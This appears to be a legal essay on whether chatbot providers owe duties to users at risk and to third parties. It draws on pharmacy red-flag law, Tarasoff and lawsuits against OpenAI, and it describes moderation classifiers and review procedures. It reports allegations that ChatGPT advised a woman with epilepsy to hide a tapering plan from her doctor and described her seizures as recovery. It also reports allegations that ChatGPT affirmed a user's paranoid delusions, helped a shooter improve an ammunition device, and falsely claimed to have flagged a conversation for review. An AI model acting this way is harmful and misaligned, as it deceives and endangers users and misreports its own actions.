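Federal law requires pharmacists to be more suspicious of prescriptions for controlled drugs, such as opioids, which the government restricts because of the risk of abuse. Under 21 C.F.R. § 1306.04(a), such a prescription is valid only if the doctor issues it for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of practice. The doctor is responsible for prescribing properly, but "a corresponding responsibility rests with the pharmacist who fills the prescription". A pharmacist who knowingly fills an invalid prescription can face penalties too, and cannot avoid them by deliberately ignoring obvious signs that it is invalid.

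Pharmacists call these signs red flags. In the Drug Enforcement Administration's enforcement decisions, red flags have included long journeys to the pharmacy, cash payments, early refills, and many customers arriving with near-identical prescriptions from one doctor. None of these proves that a prescription is invalid. A customer may have travelled 200 miles because the nearest specialist is that far away.

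A pharmacist has to resolve a red flag before supplying the drug, for example by questioning the customer, checking the state's prescription database or calling the doctor, though a call may not help much if the doctor is the reason for the suspicion. The pharmacist should also record the explanation. If the pharmacist still has good reason to believe that the prescription has no legitimate medical purpose, they must refuse to fill it.

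In a complaint filed in January 2025, the Justice Department accused Walgreens of failing to do this. It alleged that between August 2012 and March 2023 the company knowingly filled millions of unlawful prescriptions despite clear red flags. It also alleged that Walgreens pressed its pharmacists to work too fast to check prescriptions, and that its compliance staff ignored evidence of the problem and kept information about suspicious doctors from the pharmacists. In April 2025 Walgreens agreed to pay at least $300 million, and another $50 million if the company was sold, merged or transferred before its 2032 financial year. The settlement resolved the allegations without a court deciding whether they were true.

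The case is relevant to chatbots because one part of the company allegedly held warnings that never reached the people deciding whether to supply the drug. The Raines make a comparable complaint about the flags on Adam's messages. But the government was enforcing a specific regulation against Walgreens, and the Raines have no equivalent regulation that specifies when a provider must resolve a flag or refuse to continue.

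### From asking to refusing

The pharmacy cases describe four responses to a sign of danger, each more intrusive than the one before. A chatbot could do something similar at each step.

| Response | What a pharmacist can do | What a chatbot could do |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Question the customer about an allergy on file | Ask whether the user's doctor has agreed to a change in treatment |
| Warn | Explain why the drug may be dangerous for this customer | Explain why the symptoms this user has described may be dangerous |
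| Contact the prescriber | Call the doctor before filling the prescription | Help the user write to the doctor, or alert someone the user has chosen |
| Refuse | Decline to supply the drug | Decline to plan the change but keep discussing the user's safety |

The third step is the hardest to apply to chatbots. A pharmacist has the doctor's name on the prescription, while a chatbot provider may not know who is treating the user. A provider that contacted a doctor without the user's permission would also disclose private conversations, sometimes after flagging them by mistake. Helping the user write a message to the doctor avoids this problem but works only if the user sends it.

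A chatbot's refusal can be milder than a pharmacist's. A customer who is refused a drug leaves the pharmacy with nothing, but a chatbot can decline one request and still help with the underlying problem.

### A medication schedule without a doctor's approval

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old former Amazon software engineer in Seattle, took lamotrigine for epilepsy. She died in February 2026. On 27 October her parents, Qun Wan and Meiqin Xu, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco. The complaint makes eight claims, including negligence, product liability and wrongful death, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026).

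Amazon had told Wan that it was eliminating her job, and she worried that the drug was affecting her speech and would hurt her in interviews. Her parents allege that in mid-January GPT-4o gave her a plan to stop taking the drug over about 25 days. Before a doctor's appointment on 29 January, ChatGPT allegedly advised her not to mention the plan. She declined a blood test that would have measured the drug in her body, and ChatGPT allegedly praised that decision. She died about two weeks later, and the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

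She had seizures and other symptoms as she reduced the drug, and ChatGPT allegedly described them as part of her recovery, according to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026). WPXI also reports that the New York Times obtained her chat logs and found that she raised concerns about the reduction at least 158 times. ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but usually did not.

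If these allegations are true, ChatGPT had many opportunities to take the first two steps in the table. It could have asked whether a doctor had approved the plan, and warned her that new seizures were a reason to seek medical help at once. Once she reported seizures, it should have stopped helping her reduce the drug without a doctor. Its alleged conduct looks worst at the third step. OpenAI could not easily have called her doctor, but ChatGPT could at least have encouraged her to tell him about the plan. Instead, it allegedly advised her to hide it from him.

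That advice would also make it hard for OpenAI to borrow the learned intermediary doctrine by pointing out that Wan had a doctor, because the doctrine assumes that the doctor has the information needed to protect the patient. 凤凰网's *患者与ChatGPT三年27万条对话* (2026), a Chinese account of the New York Times investigation, reports that Wan had earlier used ChatGPT to compare antidepressants and draft a request to her doctor. He agreed to change her medication but thought the dose she proposed was too low to work. He could correct that proposal because he saw it, but he had no chance to correct a plan she kept from him.

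ChatGPT also had far more information about Wan than a pharmacist would. The Chinese account says she exchanged over 270,000 messages with it in three years, and The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) reports that she sent more than 1,500 a week on average in 2025. If a customer took less of a drug than her doctor had prescribed, a pharmacy's records would show little except perhaps a late refill. Wan allegedly told ChatGPT about her symptoms as they happened. But it could not examine her or run a blood test, and it had only her word for what she was taking.

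OpenAI can point out that the drug's official label warns against stopping abruptly and generally calls for a reduction in stages over at least two weeks, so a 25-day plan may not look reckless. But the label is written for doctors who can monitor the patient, and the family alleges that ChatGPT later made the reductions faster. A schedule that suits one patient may be dangerous for another, which is why the Illinois courts did not want pharmacists to judge doses. The most damaging evidence is therefore likely to be ChatGPT's response to Wan's seizures, not the length of the original plan.

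Causation will also be hard to prove. According to Law360, her parents say the drug kept their daughter alive. But according to the Chinese account, medicines that had once controlled her epilepsy had stopped working, and she sometimes had several seizures a day. OpenAI can argue that she might have died even on her usual dose. Her parents can point to the very low level of the drug in her body after death, and to evidence that she kept asking whether the plan was safe. Those questions suggest that she might have changed course if ChatGPT had told her to see her doctor. According to the Chinese account, after she stopped taking the drug she asked whether to resume it or slow down, and ChatGPT told her to continue without it the next day.

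OpenAI told the New York Times that Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, the day after she is thought to have died. The retirement may weaken her parents' request for a court order changing the safeguards on medical advice, but it does not affect what OpenAI owed her while she was using the model.

### Does a professional standard fit an unlicensed assistant?

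Doctors and pharmacists must use the skill and care of a reasonably competent member of their profession, which can demand more than ordinary care. Her parents allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. McGuireWoods (2025) reports a similar claim by the Shamblins, who say that ChatGPT effectively practised psychotherapy. In *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI*, a suit over a fatal overdose, the family also relies on a California provision that prohibits AI from making its advice appear to come from a licensed medical professional, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. One of the family's lawyers said in a Tech Justice Law Project press release that a licensed doctor who gave the same advice would face severe legal consequences.

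The missing licence does not by itself prove negligence. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a woman said that treatment by an unlicensed chiropractor had paralysed her. New York's highest court held that the jury could not infer negligence merely from his lack of a licence, because a licence would not have made the same treatment safer. But it also held that someone who offers medical treatment must meet the standard of care of those qualified to provide it. New York's legislature later made unlicensed practice evidence of negligence, so the first holding no longer applies there.

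Section 299A of the Restatement (Second) similarly requires anyone who undertakes to provide professional services to use the skill normal in that profession, unless they represent that they have less. In its terms of use, OpenAI tells people not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice, and it could argue that this is such a representation. The families' best reply is that a general disclaimer means little alongside a personal medication plan and repeated reassurance about symptoms. A court could ask what the user reasonably understood from the whole conversation, as with the list of side effects in *Cottam*.

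A professional standard would give jurors a familiar measure, because neurologists could testify about how a competent doctor responds when a patient reports seizures while reducing an anti-seizure drug. No settled custom exists for chatbots. But a competent doctor might insist on an examination or a blood test before answering, and ChatGPT can perform neither. If the standard applied to every health question, providers might refuse to explain a test result or a common side effect, and people who cannot easily see a doctor would lose the most. More referrals would help in other cases. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a pastor who alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a pulmonary embolism.

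The standard fits best when the chatbot does what a professional does for a particular patient. Ordinary care is enough when the chatbot explains what lamotrigine is for, as a reference book would. If it uses a person's diagnosis, dose and symptoms to plan a change in treatment, this resembles a consultation, and the provider should have to show that the plan meets medical standards. The boundary is not always clear, because a user may start with a general question and add personal details over several weeks. Some proposals for a professional standard would cover general-purpose assistants more broadly.

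Wan's parents may not need a professional standard to prove that OpenAI was careless. The duty in *Happel* requires a seller to act when it already knows that a particular customer is in danger, and it doesn't require a medical judgement. A user with epilepsy who reports seizures while stopping her medication is in obvious danger, and it takes no medical training to tell her to call her doctor. But Wal-Mart's pharmacists could see Happel's allergy on a screen, whereas Wan's parents would have to persuade a court that OpenAI knew what their daughter had told its software.

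## Duties to protect a user or a stranger from a known danger

Wan's parents complain mainly about what ChatGPT told their daughter. Other plaintiffs complain that OpenAI knew a user was dangerous and didn't call the police or keep him off the service. Some never used ChatGPT but lost relatives to someone who did, so they have to explain why OpenAI owed a duty to a stranger.

### Why doing nothing is usually lawful

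A person generally has no tort duty to rescue a stranger, even a child drowning in a shallow pond. The Restatement (Third) makes exceptions for special relationships. Section 40 requires schools to take reasonable care to protect their students, jailers to protect their prisoners, and businesses to protect customers on their premises. Section 41 covers dangers that one party to a relationship poses to outsiders, and it applies, for example, to parents of dependent children and to mental-health professionals with patients. Neither list is closed, so a court could add chatbot providers to either. The family of a user who died by suicide would rely on § 40, and the family of someone a user killed would rely on § 41.

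In California, a defendant who did not create the danger has a duty to protect only if there is a special relationship or another recognised source of duty. The California Supreme Court stated this rule in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), where athletes whose coach had sexually abused them sued their sport's governing body and the US Olympic Committee. Once a duty is established, courts can use the *Rowland* factors to limit it, but they can't use those factors to create one. A family therefore can't win simply by arguing that the harm was foreseeable and a phone call would have been easy.

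Plaintiffs don't need to show a special relationship if the defendant helped create the danger. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to find its travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers chasing him at high speed forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because its broadcasts had encouraged the race.

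This is why plaintiffs prefer to argue that a chatbot made a user more dangerous. The ordinary duty of care then applies, and the provider must argue for an exception. The plaintiffs may also need to prove less about what the provider knew, since the radio station knew nothing about the two drivers. But they must show that the chatbot's replies increased the risk. If they complain only that the provider did not call the police about a user whom the chatbot never encouraged or helped, they are alleging a failure to rescue and must show a special relationship.

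### *Tarasoff* and the therapist's duty

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could readily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. Officers questioned him, thought he was rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

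In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), Justice Tobriner held that a therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim if the therapist determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. This might mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step.

The therapists objected that nobody can reliably predict violence. Tobriner replied that the law required only the ordinary skill of their profession, and that in this case they had predicted it correctly. The therapists also argued that patients need confidentiality, but he thought the danger to others outweighed that need. The campus police had also known of the threat, but they owed Tarasoff no duty because they had no special relationship with her or Poddar. A provider can cite that part of the decision to argue that knowing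 of a threat is not enough to create a duty.

California later narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county had released a young offender who had said he would kill some child in his neighbourhood, and he killed a boy within a day. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn the police or local parents, because the threat identified no particular victim. A 1985 statute then protected therapists from liability for failing to predict or prevent a patient's violence, even if they should have recognised the danger, unless the patient had communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Under the current version, therapists can satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify the victim and the police.

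In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, the law professor Anat Lior (2026) counts 29 states that now require therapists to warn or protect potential victims, 17 that permit them to disclose threats, and four that have recognised no such duty.

It is unclear whether these rules save lives. Givelber, Bowers and Blitch (1984), in *Tarasoff, Myth and Reality*, surveyed therapists and found that the *Tarasoff* decision was widely known, but many thought it required a warning when it required only reasonable care. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared states that adopted these laws at different times and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by 5 percent. He suggested that some patients avoided treatment or hid their violent thoughts. His data did not show what individual patients told their therapists, and other changes in those states could have affected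 the result. But his estimate is a reason not to assume that more reporting means less violence.

The *Tarasoff* duty to warn also applies poorly to suicide. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court refused to require a psychiatrist to warn a patient's parents that she might kill herself. The court reasoned that confidentiality should give way to prevent violence against others, but not in the same way when patients endanger only themselves. The psychiatrist still owed the patient competent treatment, which might include steps to prevent her suicide.

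### Pastors and universities

A decade later the California Supreme Court considered a case about counsellors who were not therapists. Pastors at a large Protestant church in Los Angeles had counselled Kenneth Nally, who was 24. After a suicide attempt in March 1979, he told two of them that he was sorry he had survived. They told no one, apparently assuming that the hospital knew how he felt. He died by suicide a few weeks later. His parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist.

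In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), Chief Justice Lucas held that pastors who had counseled Nally, a suicidal man, had no duty to refer him to professional help. Courts had previously imposed a duty to prevent suicide on hospitals with physical charge of a patient, and the pastors had no such control. Lucas also feared that liability would discourage people from offering help, or lead them to send away anyone who sounded desperate. Two justices thought the pastors did owe Nally a limited duty to refer him to professional help but had not breached it.

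In *Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court* (2018), the same court was more willing to find a special relationship. Staff at the university's Los Angeles campus knew that a student was hearing voices and believed his classmates were insulting him. In October 2009 he stabbed one of them, Katherine Rosen, during a chemistry lab. Justice Corrigan held that a university must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in the classroom and during other activities closely tied to their courses. Students depend on a university for a safe place to learn, and the university controls that place. The duty is also limited to enrolled students in those settings.

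### Which relationship does a chatbot resemble?

A provider has more control over a conversation than Nally's pastors had. It can block a subject, change the chatbot's replies or close the account. But it cannot keep a user in a building, take away a weapon or see what happens after the user logs off. It has much less control over the user than a hospital has over a patient, though Poddar's therapists also had limited control over him.

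Some users depend on ChatGPT much more than others. Someone who asks for a recipe depends on it no more than on a cookbook. Adam Raine was allegedly spending hours a day with it before he died. His parents can compare him to Rosen, who was hurt in a setting that her university was responsible for. They can add that OpenAI designed the features that encouraged him to rely on ChatGPT. OpenAI can reply that a student must attend a lab to finish the course, whereas a user can close the app at any time.

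A chatbot is closer to the pastors than to therapists in expertise, since it has no clinical licence and the employees who review flagged accounts may also lack clinical training. *Tarasoff* held therapists to the standards of their profession, and no comparable profession exists for reviewing chat logs. But a provider can hire clinicians and build software to look for signs of danger, which few churches could do.

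Confidentiality is a weaker objection to imposing a duty to protect on chatbot providers than it was for therapists. A therapist who warns a victim breaks a promise on which the treatment depends. As Lior points out, technology companies have weaker confidentiality obligations, so a duty to protect would conflict with them less. Users may still expect privacy, whatever the terms of use say.

*Nally* is a serious obstacle for families who argue only that a provider should have referred or reported a suicidal user. They can distinguish the case when the provider had information that nobody else did. Nally's parents and doctors already knew about his suicide attempt, whereas the Raines say they did not know what Adam was telling ChatGPT. The argument for a special relationship is strongest when a provider knows that a user is a child who relies heavily on its chatbot, and much weaker when an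 adult mentions a dark thought while asking for help with a spreadsheet.

### Tumbler Ridge: a banned account and no call to police

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about violence. According to Lior, staff discussed telling the police but decided that the account did not meet the company's threshold, which required evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT.

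Survivors and families affected by the Tumbler Ridge shooting sued OpenAI for negligence in California. Thirty new plaintiffs brought the number of claims to 37 in September, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's premier blamed the new suits on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province has since sued OpenAI too.

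OpenAI cannot easily argue that it knew nothing about this user, because people there had reviewed her account. It can argue that it had no special relationship with her or her victims and no particular victim to warn. The chat logs may show whether she had identified the school or anyone in it. If she had not, even a California therapist would probably have owed her victims no duty. The plaintiffs would also have to prove that the police would have prevented an attack that came eight months after the ban.

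They therefore have good reason to rely on what ChatGPT told her as well. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) cites a *Mother Jones* report that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device she had made and advised her on how to improve it. If a jury accepts this, the case starts to resemble *Weirum*. Altman has said he is "deeply sorry" that the company did not alert the police, but his apology does not establish that the law required it to.

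No judge has yet decided whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty. In September, OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss the suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It also argued that the suits raise questions of British Columbia law and public policy. If the court agrees, *Tarasoff* and *Nally* may matter much less.

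In the latest ruling, on 3 December, Judge Corley ordered the chat logs released on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. She called ChatGPT's responses to someone who said she was a minor with mental-health problems "a central issue in these cases", which suggests the suits are about more than the phone call that was never made.

### When the intended victim warns the provider

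*Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation*, the stalking case, is closer to *Tarasoff* because the plaintiff had written to OpenAI to say she was in danger, so the company did not have to work out who was at risk. In *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004), a California appeals court held that a warning from a patient's relative, not just from the patient, could trigger a therapist's duty. Doe still has to show that OpenAI had a special relationship with the user or contributed to the danger.

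In April 2026 she obtained an order from a San Francisco judge, Harold Kahn, requiring OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing in May and to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation, which is hard to reconcile with her allegation that it had answered her warning the previous November. The order was temporary and did not decide whether OpenAI owed her damages.

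### Florida State University: a danger that nobody reviewed

On 17 April 2025 a student, Phoenix Ikner, allegedly shot and killed two people at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, Tiru Chabba, sued OpenAI in May 2026. Her *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT, taken together, "would have led any thinking human to conclude" that he was planning an imminent attack. She says that ChatGPT either failed to connect the signs or was never designed to, and that it should have alerted a person who could decide whether to involve the police.

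In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss Joshi's suit. It argued that it had no way of knowing Ikner's plans and no duty to give anyone a warning that might have stopped him, Law360 reported. Joshi replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The court does not appear to have ruled.

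OpenAI has a much stronger argument here than in the Tumbler Ridge cases that it did not know of the danger, because Joshi alleges that nobody reviewed the conversations. Florida's courts have also been less receptive to *Tarasoff*. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a Florida appeals court refused to impose a *Tarasoff* duty even on a psychiatrist, partly because violence is so hard to predict.

Joshi's better argument is that ChatGPT added to the danger by reinforcing Ikner's beliefs and helping him prepare. Florida's Supreme Court held in *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992) that a defendant whose conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk owes a duty to the people within it. OpenAI told the Associated Press, in a report carried by PBS, that the chatbot gave factual answers available from many public sources and did not encourage anything illegal. That may be a good defense if a user asked a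 single question about how a gun works, but it is less convincing if the same user asked a series of questions that made sense only as preparation for an attack.

### The Soelberg suits: one conversation, two kinds of harm

Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Both estates say that GPT-4o confirmed his paranoid delusions over hundreds of hours of conversation. It allegedly convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft in state court, according to Fortune (2025). Soelberg's estate sued OpenAI in federal court.

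These suits depend less on a duty to rescue than the Tumbler Ridge suits do. If ChatGPT turned Soelberg against his mother, it helped create the danger to her, so her estate does not need to show that OpenAI should have called the police.

In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the federal suit while the state suit went ahead, partly because a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risk the company knew about. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes him as saying that this "may not be the same risk" for Soelberg's violence towards himself and his violence towards Adams. Research on emotional dependence, for example, might have alerted OpenAI to a danger to users without suggesting that they would attack their families.

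The two risks may also call for different warnings. A notice in the app could tell Soelberg that ChatGPT might agree with false beliefs, but his mother would never see it. To protect her, OpenAI might have had to change the chatbot's replies or contact someone outside the conversation.

As Soelberg's lawyers, Hagens Berman, report, the federal court denied a motion to dismiss the case, but the motion concerned only whether that court should step aside for the state court. Judge Seeborg did not decide whether OpenAI owed Soelberg or his mother a duty. The case is now before Judge William Orrick.

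### Lior's proposal for AI companies

Lior argues that courts should extend a version of *Tarasoff* to AI companies. A company with special knowledge of a serious danger would have to take reasonable steps, such as restricting the account or alerting the authorities or an emergency contact. One attraction is that a court could ask whether the company responded reasonably to what it knew, without first deciding whether a chatbot is a product.

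In her shorter article, *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, Lior would begin with a narrow duty that arises only when a system has flagged a user's behaviour and people have reviewed it. This would cover Tumbler Ridge, where both happened, but not Joshi's claim that OpenAI failed to notice the danger.

The narrow duty might not cover Lior's own main example either. In *Gavalas v. Google*, a father alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in the five weeks before the son died by suicide, and that Google never restricted the account. Those flags would trigger the duty only if an employee had looked at them. Lior recognises that an overbroad duty could discourage monitoring, and she expects courts to reject wilful blindness. But a duty that begins with human review creates much the same incentive, because a company could avoid it by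 reviewing fewer accounts. Courts could reduce that incentive by also applying the duty when flags are so serious or numerous that a reasonable company would have had someone review them.

Over-reporting is a more difficult objection. People write violent fiction, make jokes and describe anger they will never act on. A therapist has dozens of patients and can ask one what a remark meant, but a provider has so many users that even rare mistakes could send the police to many harmless people. A visit from armed officers can be frightening or dangerous, especially for someone in a mental-health crisis. If companies faced liability only for failing to report, they would have good reason to over-report. Lawmakers could reduce that pressure by protecting companies that make a reasonable decision, whether or not they report, as many *Tarasoff* statutes protect therapists.

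Lior warns that a broad duty could also reduce users' privacy by leading companies to watch them more closely and give governments access to sensitive conversations. The federal Stored Communications Act restricts what communications services may reveal, but it lets them give messages to the authorities if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury requires it. This exception does not require companies to report users or to scan everyone's messages for emergencies. OpenAI cited the statute when it tried to keep the Tumbler Ridge logs secret, but according to CP24, Judge Corley found that the company had not shown that the statute applies to ChatGPT.

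Some users would also stop confiding. A teenager who thinks ChatGPT will call the police may say nothing, or move to a chatbot with no safeguards. Edwards's estimate makes this a serious possibility, although he studied therapists, who can treat the patients who stay. Losing a conversation with a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions might do no harm, but the loss matters more when the chatbot would have persuaded the user to talk to someone.

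These objections carry different weight for violence and for suicide. When a user threatens an identifiable person, that person has not agreed to bear the risk and usually does not know about it. A suicidal user may need privacy to ask for help at all. A sensible duty would therefore require a provider to warn or report when a threat against an identifiable person is serious and credible. For a suicidal user, it would usually start with safer replies and an offer to contact someone the user trusts.

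### What providers do now

OpenAI's policy has treated danger to others differently from danger to the user. In its August 2025 post about safeguards in long conversations, the company said that a small team reviews the conversations of users who appear to be planning to harm others. The team can ban accounts, and the company may contact the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

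After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible and would have reported the account under the new criteria. The plaintiffs may not be able to use that change to prove negligence. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally excludes evidence of later safety measures for that purpose, so that companies do not delay improvements for fear of lawsuits. The plaintiffs could still cite the change to show that a broader policy was feasible, if OpenAI disputes that.

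OpenAI treats teenagers differently from adults. In September 2025 Altman wrote that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the user's parents and, if it could not reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities. That month it introduced parental controls. Parents who have linked their account to their child's can receive an alert when the system detects possible self-harm and reviewers see signs of acute distress. The alerts do not help a teenager whose parents never linked an account, and they could make things worse for one whose parents are causing the distress.

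OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was exploring a way for adult users to name a trusted contact in advance. This would answer part of the privacy objection, because the user would have agreed to the disclosure. Other providers have relied on milder measures. *Protecting the well-being of our users* (Anthropic, 2025) describes software that detects signs of suicide risk in conversations with the chatbot Claude and displays a banner directing the user to a helpline or other support, which leaves the user to decide whether to seek help.

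A provider that offers alerts may take on a duty it would not otherwise have. Under § 42 of the Restatement (Third), someone who undertakes to reduce a risk to another person must use reasonable care if carelessness would increase the risk, or if anyone relies on the undertaking. If a mother stops checking her son's phone because the provider has promised to alert her, and a reviewer then leaves a serious warning unread for a week, she could argue that she relied on the promise. She would not need to persuade a court that a chatbot resembles a therapist to make this argument.

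## What providers can know about a user at risk

Sometimes an outsider warns a provider about a user, as the plaintiff did in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation*. Otherwise the provider depends mostly on software that scans users' messages, because its staff can read only a tiny share of them. Whether the provider had reason to know that a user was in danger therefore depends partly on what this software detects and how often it is wrong.

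### How software scores a message

A classifier is a small AI model that sorts text into categories. OpenAI offers one to developers who build apps on its models. According to OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, the classifier returns a yes-or-no flag and a score for each category of harmful content. OpenAI suggests that developers use the results to filter content, send a request for human review or take action on an account. ChatGPT's own detectors may work differently, but the flags in the Raines' complaint also consist of a category and a score.

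OpenAI's tool scores the text of a message and does not measure how much danger the writer is in. It can score the chatbot's replies as well as the user's messages, and even a safe refusal can trigger a flag. A count of flagged replies may therefore include safe ones.

Suicidal intent is also harder to recognise than some other content. OpenAI reports in its technical information for developers that the tool scores 0.826 out of 1 for detecting intent to self-harm and 0.950 for sexual content. The score reflects both how much of the content the tool finds and what share of its flags are correct. That share depends on how common the content is in the test, so the score does not show how often a flag would be correct among ChatGPT's users.

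The provider also has to choose the score at which the system responds. Lowering this threshold catches more people at risk but produces more false alarms. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT had sometimes shown content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier had underestimated its severity.

The meaning of a flag depends on what the provider built the classifier to detect. Anthropic's protocol for suicide and self-harm describes a deliberately broad system that responds to users who may be suicidal, people asking how to help someone else, and fiction about suicide. Because a flag only brings up the helpline banner, a false alarm does the user little harm. A flag from this system shows that a helpline might be useful to someone, which is much weaker evidence that the user was at risk than a flag from a classifier designed to identify users in immediate danger. Families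 will need discovery to learn which kind of classifier produced the flag in their case.

### Connecting messages over time

A request that looks harmless can mean something different if the user wrote the day before about wanting to die. In May 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries" for such cases. A specially trained model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT uses them in later conversations if a serious concern arises. OpenAI keeps the notes only for a limited time.

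In OpenAI's tests, the share of safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases rose by 50 percent in long conversations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, it rose by 39 percent across separate conversations. These figures do not show how often the chatbot still failed, because a 50 percent improvement could mean a rise from 40 to 60 percent or from 60 to 90 percent. The notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which suggests that some contained mistakes. But testers had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the notes, so OpenAI would find it hard to argue that the system makes ChatGPT worse for users who are not at risk.

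The summaries also limit what a provider can claim not to have known. If a company stores a note that a user recently described a suicide attempt, it has a specific fact about that user in a form designed for use, and it can no longer argue that the warning was scattered across unconnected messages.

### When a person reads the conversation

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains when staff may review an adult's conversation about self-harm. The user first names another adult, who must accept the role. If the software later detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the situation. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up, without extracts from the chat. OpenAI aims to complete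 the review in under an hour.

Reviewers may never learn this way about an adult who has not named a contact. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warns that someone already in crisis may find the feature hard to set up.

OpenAI can review conversations about violence without the user opting in. According to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff assess flagged accounts by reading the surrounding conversation and looking for patterns over time. They pass the most serious cases on for deeper investigation.

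These procedures do not always work as described. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it must review. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that the alerts meant for teenagers' families failed.

A chatbot's own account of how conversations are reviewed is poor evidence. ChatGPT told Allan Brooks, one of the plaintiffs who say it made them delusional, that it had flagged their conversation for review. According to Futurism, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the transcript, says ChatGPT cannot do this. The message therefore would not prove that anyone at OpenAI knew about Brooks. It could still support a claim about the chatbot's design, because a user who believes help is coming may stop looking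 for it.

### Estimating a user's age

A user's age affects which safeguards apply and how serious a warning sign looks, but children can lie about it. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes software that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The software bases its estimate on the age the user gave, how long the account has existed, and when and how the person uses it. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists general topics of conversation. If the software predicts that a user is under 18, or the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies extra protections. A misclassified adult can correct the mistake with a selfie or, in some countries, an identity document.

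OpenAI's age-prediction system at one point classified about 12 percent of minors as adults, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Around 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT every week, so that error rate would misclassify about 12 million of them. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no system could be perfect.

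A prediction that a user is 15 gives OpenAI some reason to know that it is dealing with a child. If OpenAI predicts that the user is an adult, it may still have reason to know otherwise when the user has claimed to be a minor in a conversation. Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be adults. Its classifiers flag anyone who mentions being under 18, and the company closes the account if a review confirms this.

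### How often a flag is right

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week about 0.15 percent of users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that about 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and the two groups overlap. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15 percent is 1.2 million people. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) gave 1.35 million, based on a later figure of 900 million users. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in how it measures them could change the estimate significantly.

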